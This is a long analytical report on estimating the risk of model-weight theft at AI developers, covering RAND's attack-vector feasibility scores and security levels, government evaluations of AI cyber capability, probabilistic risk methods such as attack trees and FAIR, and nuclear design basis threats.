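Scores never fall from one class to the next, because RAND defines each class to include the capacities of those below it. But greater capacity helps much more with some attacks than with others. The score for bribery rises from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a criminal syndicate. The score for incorrect configuration starts at 2 and never exceeds 3, presumably because this attack depends on a mistake by the defender.

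### What one score means

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. For example, the score of 2 for individual zero-days at OC2 means a lone professional has a 20–40% chance of finding an unknown flaw and using it to help reach the weights.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere, equivalent to RAND's lowest security level, SL1. A frontier developer should be better defended than that, so the scores don't estimate its present risk. If a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, such as physical protection built into the hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence, so the target is not the same in every row.

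An attack also counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several more steps remain. For example, running code on a company device counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not if it's a random device with no useful permissions.

Each score covers whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead. RAND's assessment of the attacker's ability includes any earlier attacks that the current one depends on, so the score for a late step in an operation already covers some of the difficulty of the steps before it.

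RAND is less clear about whose chances the scores describe. In the box that defines the scores, RAND says they represent the actor in each class who is best at the given attack, but its note beneath the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The difference is largest for OC3, which contains both criminal gangs and insiders. If the scores follow the best actor, the OC3 column combines a researcher's access with a gang's hacking skill, and there may be no single attacker who has both.

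### A list without a structure

The list doesn't show which vectors are alternatives and which have to occur together. RAND treats the vectors as part of a "cyber kill chain", the whole set of actions in an offensive operation, and acknowledges that scoring them separately doesn't account for an attacker's ability to string them together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reused the nine categories in 2026, add that the categories are based on different criteria. Some group vectors by target, some by method and some by the access the attacker needs.

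An analyst could still try to sort the vectors into the example tree. Social engineering and zero-days would go under a1 (the foothold), and "expanding illegitimate access" under a2 (reaching the weight store). Bribery and candidate placement, which means getting an agent hired, would go under b1 (insider access), and the supply chain vectors under c1. But none of the nine categories is devoted to a3 (moving the data out), the only step on every path, so the analyst would have to get its value from another source.

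### Two ways to misuse the scores

Suppose an analyst treats all 38 vectors as independent alternatives and uses the middle of each band as the probability. For an OC1 operation, 28 vectors have a score of 1, seven have a 2 and three have a 3. The chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.9²⁸ × 0.7⁷ × 0.5³ ≈ 99.95%.

This total doesn't measure an amateur's chance of stealing the weights, because each success is only a step towards them. It also isn't a believable estimate of the chance of getting one step closer, because one amateur with a few days to spare can't attempt 38 kinds of attack. The midpoints also give that person a 10% chance of carrying out a military takeover. The 28 vectors with a score of 1 would alone bring the total to 94.8%, although the true chance for many of them must be close to zero.

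Choosing lower values doesn't fix the calculation. If all 28 get a probability of zero and the other ten get the bottom of their bands, the combined probability is still 95.5%. Most of the error comes from treating ten attempts by the same person, with the same skills and against the same company, as independent.

RAND's summary gives this reading some support. It says that in most cases vulnerability to just one vector can compromise an organisation's security, which would make the vectors alternatives, each sufficient alone. But the scores use a weaker definition of success, which includes attacks that achieve nothing unless others follow.

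The opposite mistake is to multiply scores along a chain. If an operation has five independent steps, each with a score of 5, the chance that all five succeed is between 33% (0.8⁵) and 100%. Using the midpoints gives 59% (0.9⁵). If the steps may not be independent, the lower limit falls to zero. An operation with top scores throughout might therefore fail more often than not, and the table doesn't contain enough information to tell.

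Multiplication can also count the same difficulty twice. At OC1, social engineering scores 3 and expanding illegitimate access scores 2, so multiplying the midpoints (0.5 × 0.3) gives a 15% chance of succeeding at the first and then the second. But if the experts already accounted for the difficulty of gaining initial access when they chose the 2, the chance of succeeding at both is closer to 30%.

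### The 20% line

RAND itself uses the scores more simply, to help decide which defences belong at each of its five security levels. A defence against a vector is first included at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker has a score above 1. Defences against individual zero-days, for example, start at SL2 because OC1 has a score of 1 and OC2 has a 2. A 5 has the same effect as a 2, so the rule reduces the table to Schneier's markings of possible and impossible, with the boundary at a 20% chance of success.

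Counting the scores above 1 shows where the rule adds defences:

| Class | Vectors with a score above 1 | Vectors that first pass the line here |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 |
| OC3 | 29 | 14 |
| OC4 | 37 | 8 |
| OC5 | 38 | 1 |

RAND's text says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. The table has nine: intentional backdoors, model extraction, side-channel attacks, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, candidate placement and organisational leverage attacks. Eight of these become likely feasible at OC4, but military takeover scores 1 at OC4 and reaches 2 only at OC5, so the text's count is correct for OC4 alone. The study's summary says that "about a dozen" vectors are feasible only for states, which is harder to reconcile with the table.

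The last row of the count shows a limit of the rule. Military takeover is the only vector that first becomes feasible at OC5, so the rule alone would add nothing to SL5 except protection against soldiers. RAND's SL5 requires far more than that. Top-priority state operations differ from ordinary ones mainly because they are better at the same attacks, and a rule with a single threshold can't capture that improvement. The score for candidate placement rises from 3 to 5, and the score for digital access to air-gapped networks (those with no connection to the outside) rises from 2 to 4. The number of vectors that score 5 rises from nine to twenty.

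RAND used judgement to deal with the problem. It also considered how defences interact and whether a second layer would hold if the first failed, and it revised the levels over several rounds of consultation. It describes this as adapting to the experts' feedback rather than following a strict formula, so the scores informed the levels but aren't enough to reconstruct them.

The position of the line is also open to question, because RAND calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible" even though that score covers chances of success up to 20%. If the true chance is 10%, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success. This matters most for amateurs and lone professionals, who are numerous and score 1 on most of the vectors.

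Small changes in the experts' estimates have large effects near the threshold. If the experts raised their estimate for one vector from 15% to 25%, its countermeasures would move down at least one security level, whereas a rise from 25% to 95% would not change the level. At OC3, nine vectors have a score of 1 and ten have a score of 2, so half of the 38 vectors are in the two bands next to the threshold.

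### Where the experts disagreed

The table gives one number for each vector and class, with no measure of spread. A 3 could mean that every expert thought the chance was about even, or that half said 1 and half said 5. RAND describes the disagreements in words instead.

The experts disagreed relatively little about the 15 vectors in the four categories of ordinary digital security, which are running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. They disagreed widely about the 18 vectors that involve unusual access to data or networks, physical entry, supply chains or human intelligence. Side-channel attacks were especially contentious, as was direct access to zero-days at scale (a ready supply of unknown flaws), even though the latter belongs to one of the less disputed categories.

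Most experts agreed that the feasibility of the five AI-specific vectors was very uncertain, both at the time and for the future. They also came to agree that insiders were a significant source of risk through many kinds of attack, not just bribery or extortion.

The experts also agreed much more about attacker classes OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. This weakens the table's most important boundary, between defending against criminals and defending against states, because it depends largely on the scores with the least agreement. Of the nine vectors that only states can manage, seven are in categories where opinions varied widely, and an eighth, model extraction, is in the group that most experts thought uncertain.

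RAND warns that the scores may underestimate the threat. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Capable states probably also have methods that no one on the panel had heard of. And most of the analysis assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use force. These are good reasons to suspect that some scores are too low, but we can't tell from them by how much.

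### The 2026 study of algorithmic insights

A second RAND panel rated attacks on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, but most of the ratings are older because the main workshop was in May 2025. Twenty experts took part. Ten attended in person, and ten completed the exercises in their own time. Two weeks before the workshop, participants rated the attacks and defences on worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

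The study lists 44 vectors and describes 38 as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new, but only about 30 appear by name in both lists. The later list omits password cracking, model distillation and zero-days at scale, among others, and includes seduction and leaks through coding assistants without marking them as new. Even if both studies had published full scores, readers could compare only some of them.

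The ratings also measure something different. In 2026 the experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They don't explain the conversion, but a score built from such answers reflects how many experts said yes. As an invented example, suppose ten experts all think an attack has a 30% chance of success and all consider that feasible. The attack would get a 2 on the 2024 scale but a 5 on a scale based on the share of yes answers.

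The study's account of the ratings is inconsistent. The methods chapter describes yes-or-no ratings, but according to a later chapter, the experts used a scale of 1 to 5 and followed the 2024 method. It cites Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing sensitive knowledge between separate groups. The study's list of tables doesn't include the scores either, so outsiders can't check the findings based on them.

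In one improvement on the 2024 design, the experts also rated how well the defences would work, and the researchers compared those ratings with the attacker's perceived capability to calculate "gap scores". For example, if the experts gave OC3 a 4 on a vector but gave the measures at the matching security level a 2 against it (invented scores), the gap would suggest that the level was too weak. The 2024 scores can't be used to test a security level in this way, because they all assume a company with minimal defences.

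The qualitative findings of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree with the 2024 table. They describe exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker, and both scored 3 at OC1 in 2024. They also describe software supply chain attacks as feasible for every class, but the closest vector in 2024, code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase, scored only 1 at OC1. The difference could mean that such attacks became easier, but it could also reflect that insights are stored on many more devices than weights are, and that a different panel answered a different question.

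The later study also suggests that professional background may be one reason experts disagree. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, including measures against side-channel attacks, was necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. The 2024 experts had also disagreed about side-channel attacks. If background shapes the answers this much, a panel with more former intelligence officers might have given higher scores to the vectors that only states can manage, based on the same evidence.

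### How the 2024 scores have aged

RAND's scores describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as open to very rapid change, namely social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the two zero-day vectors, though they are among the attacks for which AI systems have since become most useful.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how fast this has happened. One of them simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts and was the first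 model to complete a second simulated attack, in three of ten. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the 32-step attack.

These tests measure the ability to chain steps together, which RAND's table leaves out. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. RAND's top band would also include a model with an 81% chance at each step, which would almost never finish.

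However, the simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. They have no active defenders, the model isn't penalised for setting off alerts, and it starts with access to the network. The results are therefore evidence of how far an attacker could get in a weakly defended network after gaining access. RAND's scores also assume weak defences, so the tests are more relevant to them than to the security of a frontier developer. AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

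RAND gave individual zero-days a 1 at OC1 and a 2 at OC2. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports tests on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND study.

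A model's performance in tests differs from what an amateur can do with it. OpenAI says it strengthened Astra's protections against misuse, and a developer can close the accounts of customers who get round them. Account closures can't stop the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, and these models are catching up. In 2025, AISI found them six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder, reporting AISI's later results, puts the gap at four to five months on a set of 70 tasks, though it is wider on the simulated networks.

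The cost may no longer stop an amateur either. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, under $5 per million tokens, an attempt would cost less than half the $1,000 maximum budget of an OC1 operation. However, the largest current models may cost more to run, and a single attempt may fail.

An analyst can update the table for this either by keeping the amateur in OC1 and raising the scores, or by moving the amateur to a higher class and leaving the scores alone. RAND's definitions allow the second approach because they compare each operation with what a given number of people could do. A lone attacker whose software does the work of ten professionals might qualify as OC3. Either approach is defensible, but doing both counts the same improvement twice.

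Defenders have the same tools, and AISI notes that they report significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, attackers can't use it as a zero-day. For its scores, RAND assumed a company with the security measures that are available everywhere, and those measures may improve too. The scores for attacks on software could therefore rise by less than the test results suggest, particularly at companies that install updates promptly. Models that find software flaws have less effect on the scores for armed break-ins or for getting an agent hired.

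For a developer that uses RAND's rule, the scores of 1 for attacks on software at OC1 and OC2 are the most urgent to review. If the score for individual zero-days rose from 1 to 2 at OC1, the measures against them would move from SL2 to SL1. If the score for zero-days at scale rose from 1 to 2 at OC2, the measures against them would move from SL3 to SL2. At OC4, the two vectors already have scores of 5 and 4, so no increase would change the security level.

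## The case for probabilities with stated uncertainty

A RAND score of 2 could come from an expert who thinks an attack has a 30% chance of success, give or take 5 points, or from one whose best guess is also 30% but who would believe anything from 5% to 80%. People who favour probabilities want experts to record that difference, though they don't claim to know the chance that someone will steal a model's weights. They argue that an expert who knows little should give a wide range, because a rating alone doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is.

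### Replacing the ratings

Hubbard and Seiersen (2023), in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, make the best-known case for this view. The first edition appeared in 2016, and Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, describes its question as whether anyone can do better than rating scales. Their answer replaces each part of a risk matrix with a numerical equivalent. Actica Consulting's *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, a set of slides on the method, lists the substitutions:

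| In a risk matrix | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Likelihood from 1 to 5 | The probability that the event happens in a stated period |
| Impact from 1 to 5 | A range of money that the assessor is 90% sure contains the loss |
| A position on the grid | A loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing at least each amount |
| Risk categories | A comparison with the losses the organisation will tolerate, and a ranking of defences by their return |

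Suppose a developer has a 12.2% chance of theft this year and is 90% sure that a theft would cost between $50 million and $2 billion (invented figures). If the loss follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for amounts with a long upper tail, the developer has about a 10% chance of losing at least $100 million this year and a 1.9% chance of losing at least $1 billion. A board can decide whether to accept each of these risks. The average loss from a theft is about $590 million, well above the median of $316 million, because the small chance of a very large loss raises the average.

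A review of the book from INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, notes the book's survey-based claim that many decision-makers choose methods that make them more confident without improving their performance, then fail to measure how good their forecasts are. That criticism also applies to people who produce probabilities and never check them.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Freund and Jack Jones explain in a book, is a fixed way to break a risk into parts. Threat event frequency is how often attackers act against an asset in a year, and vulnerability is the chance that such an action causes a loss. Multiplying the two gives the loss event frequency. The analyst then estimates the size of the loss, separating the organisation's direct losses from those that follow when customers, regulators or others react. The analyst gives each factor a range,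 and a simulation combines the ranges.

An attack tree can be used in FAIR to estimate vulnerability. With two attempts a year and a 12.2% chance that each succeeds, the loss event frequency is 0.24 thefts a year. For weights, the chance of at least one theft (about 23% if the attempts are independent) is more useful, because the developer can't undo the first theft. FAIR also measures only the organisation's own losses, so if a thief uses the model to harm other people, that harm counts only to the extent that it causes losses for the developer, for example through fines or lawsuits.

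*The Moon Exploded*, a newsletter that recommends both books, claims there is "really no math involved at all". Software can do the arithmetic, but it is harder to come up with well-founded ranges to put into it.

### Asking experts for a range

The analyst first has to define the event and the period, such as "someone outside the company obtains a complete copy of the weights within the next 12 months". Experts also need to know which defences to assume. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated twice how severe various harms from AI would be over five years, once assuming that existing practices continue and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study isn't about theft, but a developer could ask for two estimates in the same way, to compare its present defences with a planned improvement.

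Most structured elicitation descends from the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first makes estimates alone and gives written reasons. The group then discusses the points of greatest disagreement, and each expert makes a second estimate, which doesn't have to match the others.

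For each value, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. For a3, the step of moving the data out, an expert might give a low of 5%, a high of 50% and a best guess of 20%, with 90% confidence in the range.

The analyst then combines the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each test question, they give a low, middle and high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. Experts whose results come close to these rates get more weight, especially if their ranges are narrow, and those who miss badly get none.

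Suppose three experts give mean estimates of 10%, 20% and 45% for a3. Equal weights give a combined value of 25%, and the example tree then has a 15.2% chance of theft. If the experts instead get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their answers to the test questions, the combined value is 16.5% and the chance of theft is 10.0%. For theft of model weights, the questions might come from past penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break in. However, skill at predicting the results of those tests may not carry over to operations by states.

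Averaging the experts' estimates separately for each step can hide the fact that an expert who gives a high probability for one step may also give a high one for the next. Suppose one expert thinks the defences are good and gives a2 (reaching the weight store) 20% and a3 5%, while another gives 80% and 35%. The averages are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. But the first expert's values imply a 1% chance of completing both steps and the second's imply 28%, an average of 14.5%. SaferAI's simulation therefore takes all the values in a run from the same expert.

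### Ranges on the example tree

Suppose the experts agree only that a3 lies between 5% and 50%, and the other steps keep their earlier values. The attacker has a 60.8% chance of getting far enough to attempt a3. The chance of theft therefore lies between 3% (0.608 × 0.05) and 30% (0.608 × 0.5), a tenfold range that includes the earlier figure of 12.2%.

To find out which parts of that range are more likely, the analyst needs a distribution for a3. A simple choice is the PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a lowest and a highest value, with an average of

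(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

The most likely value for a3 is 20%, and the average is 22.5%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain step, calculates the chance of theft and repeats this thousands of times. Here the average chance of theft is 13.7%, and 90% of the results fall between about 6% and 23%. That spread represents the experts' uncertainty, and further evidence could narrow it.

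The other steps are uncertain too. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes how to find the step with the most influence, by varying one leaf step at a time and seeing how far the goal's probability spreads. Two calculations per step are enough, because the goal's probability changes in a straight line as the step's probability changes. With invented ranges for all five steps:

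| Step | Plausible range | Chance of theft across that range |
|---|---|---|
| a1, foothold | 60–95% | 11.3–12.8% |
| a2, reaching the weight store | 20–80% | 8.5–15.9% |
| a3, moving the data out | 5–50% | 3.0–30.4% |
| b1, insider access | 10–60% | 9.9–15.5% |
| c1, supplier compromise | 10–70% | 11.7–12.6% |

The range for c1 is wider than the range for a3 but hardly affects the total. A developer that wants a better estimate of the chance of theft should study a3 before suppliers.

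*Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) addresses cases where analysts have data only for steps above the leaves of the tree, or data that conflict. Its method lets the analyst enter those values as well and treats them as constraints on the rest. For example, if tests showed that the whole intrusion path succeeds at most 5% of the time, and a1 and a2 really are 80% and 50%, then a3 can't be higher than 12.5%. The upper limit on the chance of theft would fall from 30% to 7.6%.

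If the steps depend on one another, the analyst can use a Bayesian network. Each step is a node, with arrows from the factors that influence it and a table of its probabilities for each combination of those factors. To account for the skill that affects every step, the analyst adds a node for the attacker's strength with an arrow to each one. In the earlier example, the attacker was equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong attacker gains a foothold and reaches the weight store 76% of the time, and a weak one only 13%. If the developer finds that an intruder has completed both steps, the probability that the intruder is strong therefore rises from 50% to 85%, and the chance that the intruder can also move the data out rises from 20% to about 31%. A network can also include attack trees, and Murray and colleagues keep small ones inside theirs.

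### Models of AI misuse

The most developed quantitative models for frontier AI concern misuse, meaning harm that people do with an AI system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. None of the nine estimates the chance that someone steals an AI developer's weights.

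SaferAI's case for estimating probabilities early comes from nuclear power. *WASH-1400*, the first systematic study of the probabilities of reactor accidents, appeared in 1975, although one adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a SaferAI post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the American nuclear regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with minor events of that kind. The precedent is weaker for attacks, however, because attackers choose when to act, unlike reactor parts that fail.

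The work is also slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models prompted to act as experts. On the ransomware model, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ more than tenfold. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and considers them better suited to comparisons.

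The estimates have also aged, since the setting for the best AI of the time dates from October 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

SaferAI decided against attack trees for these models. It wanted to represent whole classes of target, and a tree built for one typical network would miss the variety within a class. It also found that data for specific networks are scarce and that a detailed tree needs too many expert estimates. The first reason matters little to a developer analysing its own network, but the other two apply fully to weight theft.

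In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use SaferAI's approach to assess when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, which is again a question about misuse. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative. They give no threshold for biological weapons because they judge the evidence too thin. Their cybercrime figure leaves out the theft of intellectual property, which is much of what a developer would lose if its weights were stolen.

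One part of their model could still help estimate the impact of a theft. They multiply expected harm by a factor for how people access the AI system, set at 1 for public access over the internet. The factor can be higher for weights that anyone can download, since users can copy and modify them and remove the safeguards. A thief can do the same with a stolen copy.

### Invented distributions and false precision

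A critic can reply that a made-up distribution is no better than a made-up number. The shape of the curve certainly matters. Three analysts who all accept that a3 lies between 5% and 50% could reach these results:

| How the analyst spreads belief over the range | Average chance of theft | Probability that the chance is above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all values | 16.7% | 56% |
| PERT, peaking at 20% | 13.7% | 38% |
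| Evenly over each doubling (5–10%, 10–20% and so on) | 11.9% | 31% |

Simulation makes the effect of the chosen curve harder to notice. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error on the PERT average is only about 0.1 percentage points, but choosing a different curve moves the average by two or three points. More runs reduce the margin of error but don't correct for a wrong curve.

In SaferAI's state espionage model, the closest of its models to weight theft, the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without it. This was partly because the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Such ranges lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For a3, replacing the range of 5% to 50% with 15% to 25% leaves the best guess at 20% but cuts the average from 22.5%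 to 20%.

Defenders of probabilities have two good replies. One is that other people can dispute a published estimate and its reasons. SaferAI tested this by changing three of the twelve estimates in a model, along with their justifications, before sending it to a reviewer. His comments on all three were closer to the original values than to the altered ones. But the test had only one reviewer, and he knew some values might be false.

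The other reply is to use intervals without distributions. If each of the five steps in the example tree can take any value in its range, the chance of theft lies between 1% and 46%, whatever the shape of the distributions. *QuADTool* (2024) presents software that similarly carries error bounds up an attack tree without assuming how the uncertainty is distributed. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which represent a vague value such as "about 20%" by rating how well each exact figure fits it.

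Intervals can also look more certain than they are. Suppose the experts are 90% sure of each of the five ranges. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is only 59%, and without that assumption it could be as low as 50%. To be 90% sure that all five are right without assuming independence, an analyst needs ranges that the experts are each 98% sure of, and those will be wider.

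### Attacks outside the model

A range on a3 doesn't account for theft by a route missing from the tree. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for routes that the analyst hasn't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the example tree had a 10% leak (an invented figure), the chance of theft would be 20.9% instead of 12.2%. The leak would also reduce the benefit of every listed defence. Halving a3 would lower the total to 15.5%, a cut of about a quarter, whereas without the leak it would cut the total by half.

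In the comments on SaferAI's post, a reader called Fabien argued that what matters most is whether a model includes every consideration that could greatly change the result. His examples included attackers who put in more effort when attacks pay well and governments that intervene when damage gets too high. He thought asking experts directly for the total would be more accurate, since they can take such considerations into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. SaferAI also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a total doesn't show.

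SaferAI hopes to estimate probabilities both step by step and directly, then compare the results, which would suit weight theft too. If the tree gives 12% and the same experts separately estimate the total at 30%, then either their values for the steps are too low or they have in mind routes that the tree omits, and the analyst can ask them which it is.

### Whether any plausible value changes the choice

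A rough range for a probability is often enough for a developer to make a decision. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million, it expects one attempt this year, and it is considering a control that would halve the attacker's chance of reaching the weight store (all figures here are invented). The control would reduce the expected loss by $3.9 million if a3 is 5% and by $38.5 million if a3 is 50%. At a price of $2 million, the control is worth buying anywhere in that range, so the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate of a3 for this decision.

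At a price of $10 million, the control pays for itself only if a3 is above 13%. All three curves in the earlier table have averages above that, so the disagreement about their shape doesn't change the decision. But the range includes values below 13%, so a cheap test that could show a3 is that low would be worth running before the developer buys the control.

Suppose instead that the developer must choose between this control and an equally expensive one that halves the chance of insider access. Both savings are proportional to a3, so a3 doesn't affect which is larger, even though it is the main source of uncertainty about the total. With the other values unchanged, protecting the weight store is better if the chance of insider access is below 44%, and checking insiders is better if it is above. The experts' range for that chance is 10% to 60%, which includes 44%, so the developer should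 study insider access before choosing.

The number of independent attempts the developer faces doesn't change that ranking, but it does affect whether the control is worth $10 million. If a serious attempt comes only once in ten years, the control saves at most $3.9 million a year, even with a3 at 50%. A developer that can't tell whether to expect one attempt a year or one a decade therefore can't decide whether to buy the control.

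## The case for fixing the attacker's capacity in advance

A developer can describe the attacker it fears even if it can't tell whether to expect one serious attempt a year or one a decade. It can specify the attacker's staff, money, time and starting access, then ask whether its defences would stop an operation of that size. The question is conditional on an attack, so nobody has to estimate how likely a state is to attack. The answer also gives the security team a definite target.

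### Design basis threats in nuclear security

For decades, nuclear regulators have defined the attacker's capacity in advance. A design basis threat is a written description of the attackers, both outsiders and insiders, that a site's security must withstand. A government authority usually writes it with help from intelligence agencies, and the site's operator plans its guards, barriers and alarms to match. The public version from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons, may use a vehicle bomb and may have help from an employee. The commission keeps some details secret, including the number of attackers.

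The operator of a power plant has to be able to defend the plant if such a group attacks, and it doesn't estimate the chance that one will do so this year. The commission tests the defense with mock assaults at least once every three years.

A design basis threat also limits what the operator is responsible for. American rules don't require reactor operators to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because national defence is the government's job. An AI developer that tries to withstand state operations therefore takes on attackers that a reactor operator can leave to the government.

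### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND's security levels apply the same idea to model weights. Many general security frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, and RAND argues that organisations then reach very different ideas of what robust security means. That is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but less so when a theft could harm the public. RAND therefore defines each level by the attacker it should stop:

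| Level | Attacker | RAND's claim for a system at this level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | OC2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews of security |
| SL3 | OC3 | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
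| SL4 | OC4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND used its feasibility scores to help assign the measures, and it calls the resulting lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer could miss a measure and still stop the attacker, or implement every measure and still fail. Extra investment in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

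The levels leave out some attackers a reader might expect. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

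### How impact determines the attacker

A risk matrix combines impact with likelihood. When the attacker is fixed in advance, impact instead determines which attacker the developer has to withstand. The developer tests what a model can do and compares the results with capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a small group make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment.

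Thresholds can separate cases that share the top band of an impact scale. A model that could help kill millions would cross a weapons threshold, while one whose theft would mainly cost the company money would not. But thresholds also create jumps, because two models with almost the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of one and require very different security budgets.

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, and most such initiatives are voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

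### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It introduced these protections in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

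Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic judged ASL-3 security by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The attackers in scope included criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and employees. State programmes counted only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, so the standard excluded any state operation aimed specifically at Anthropic's weights, even a routine OC4 one.

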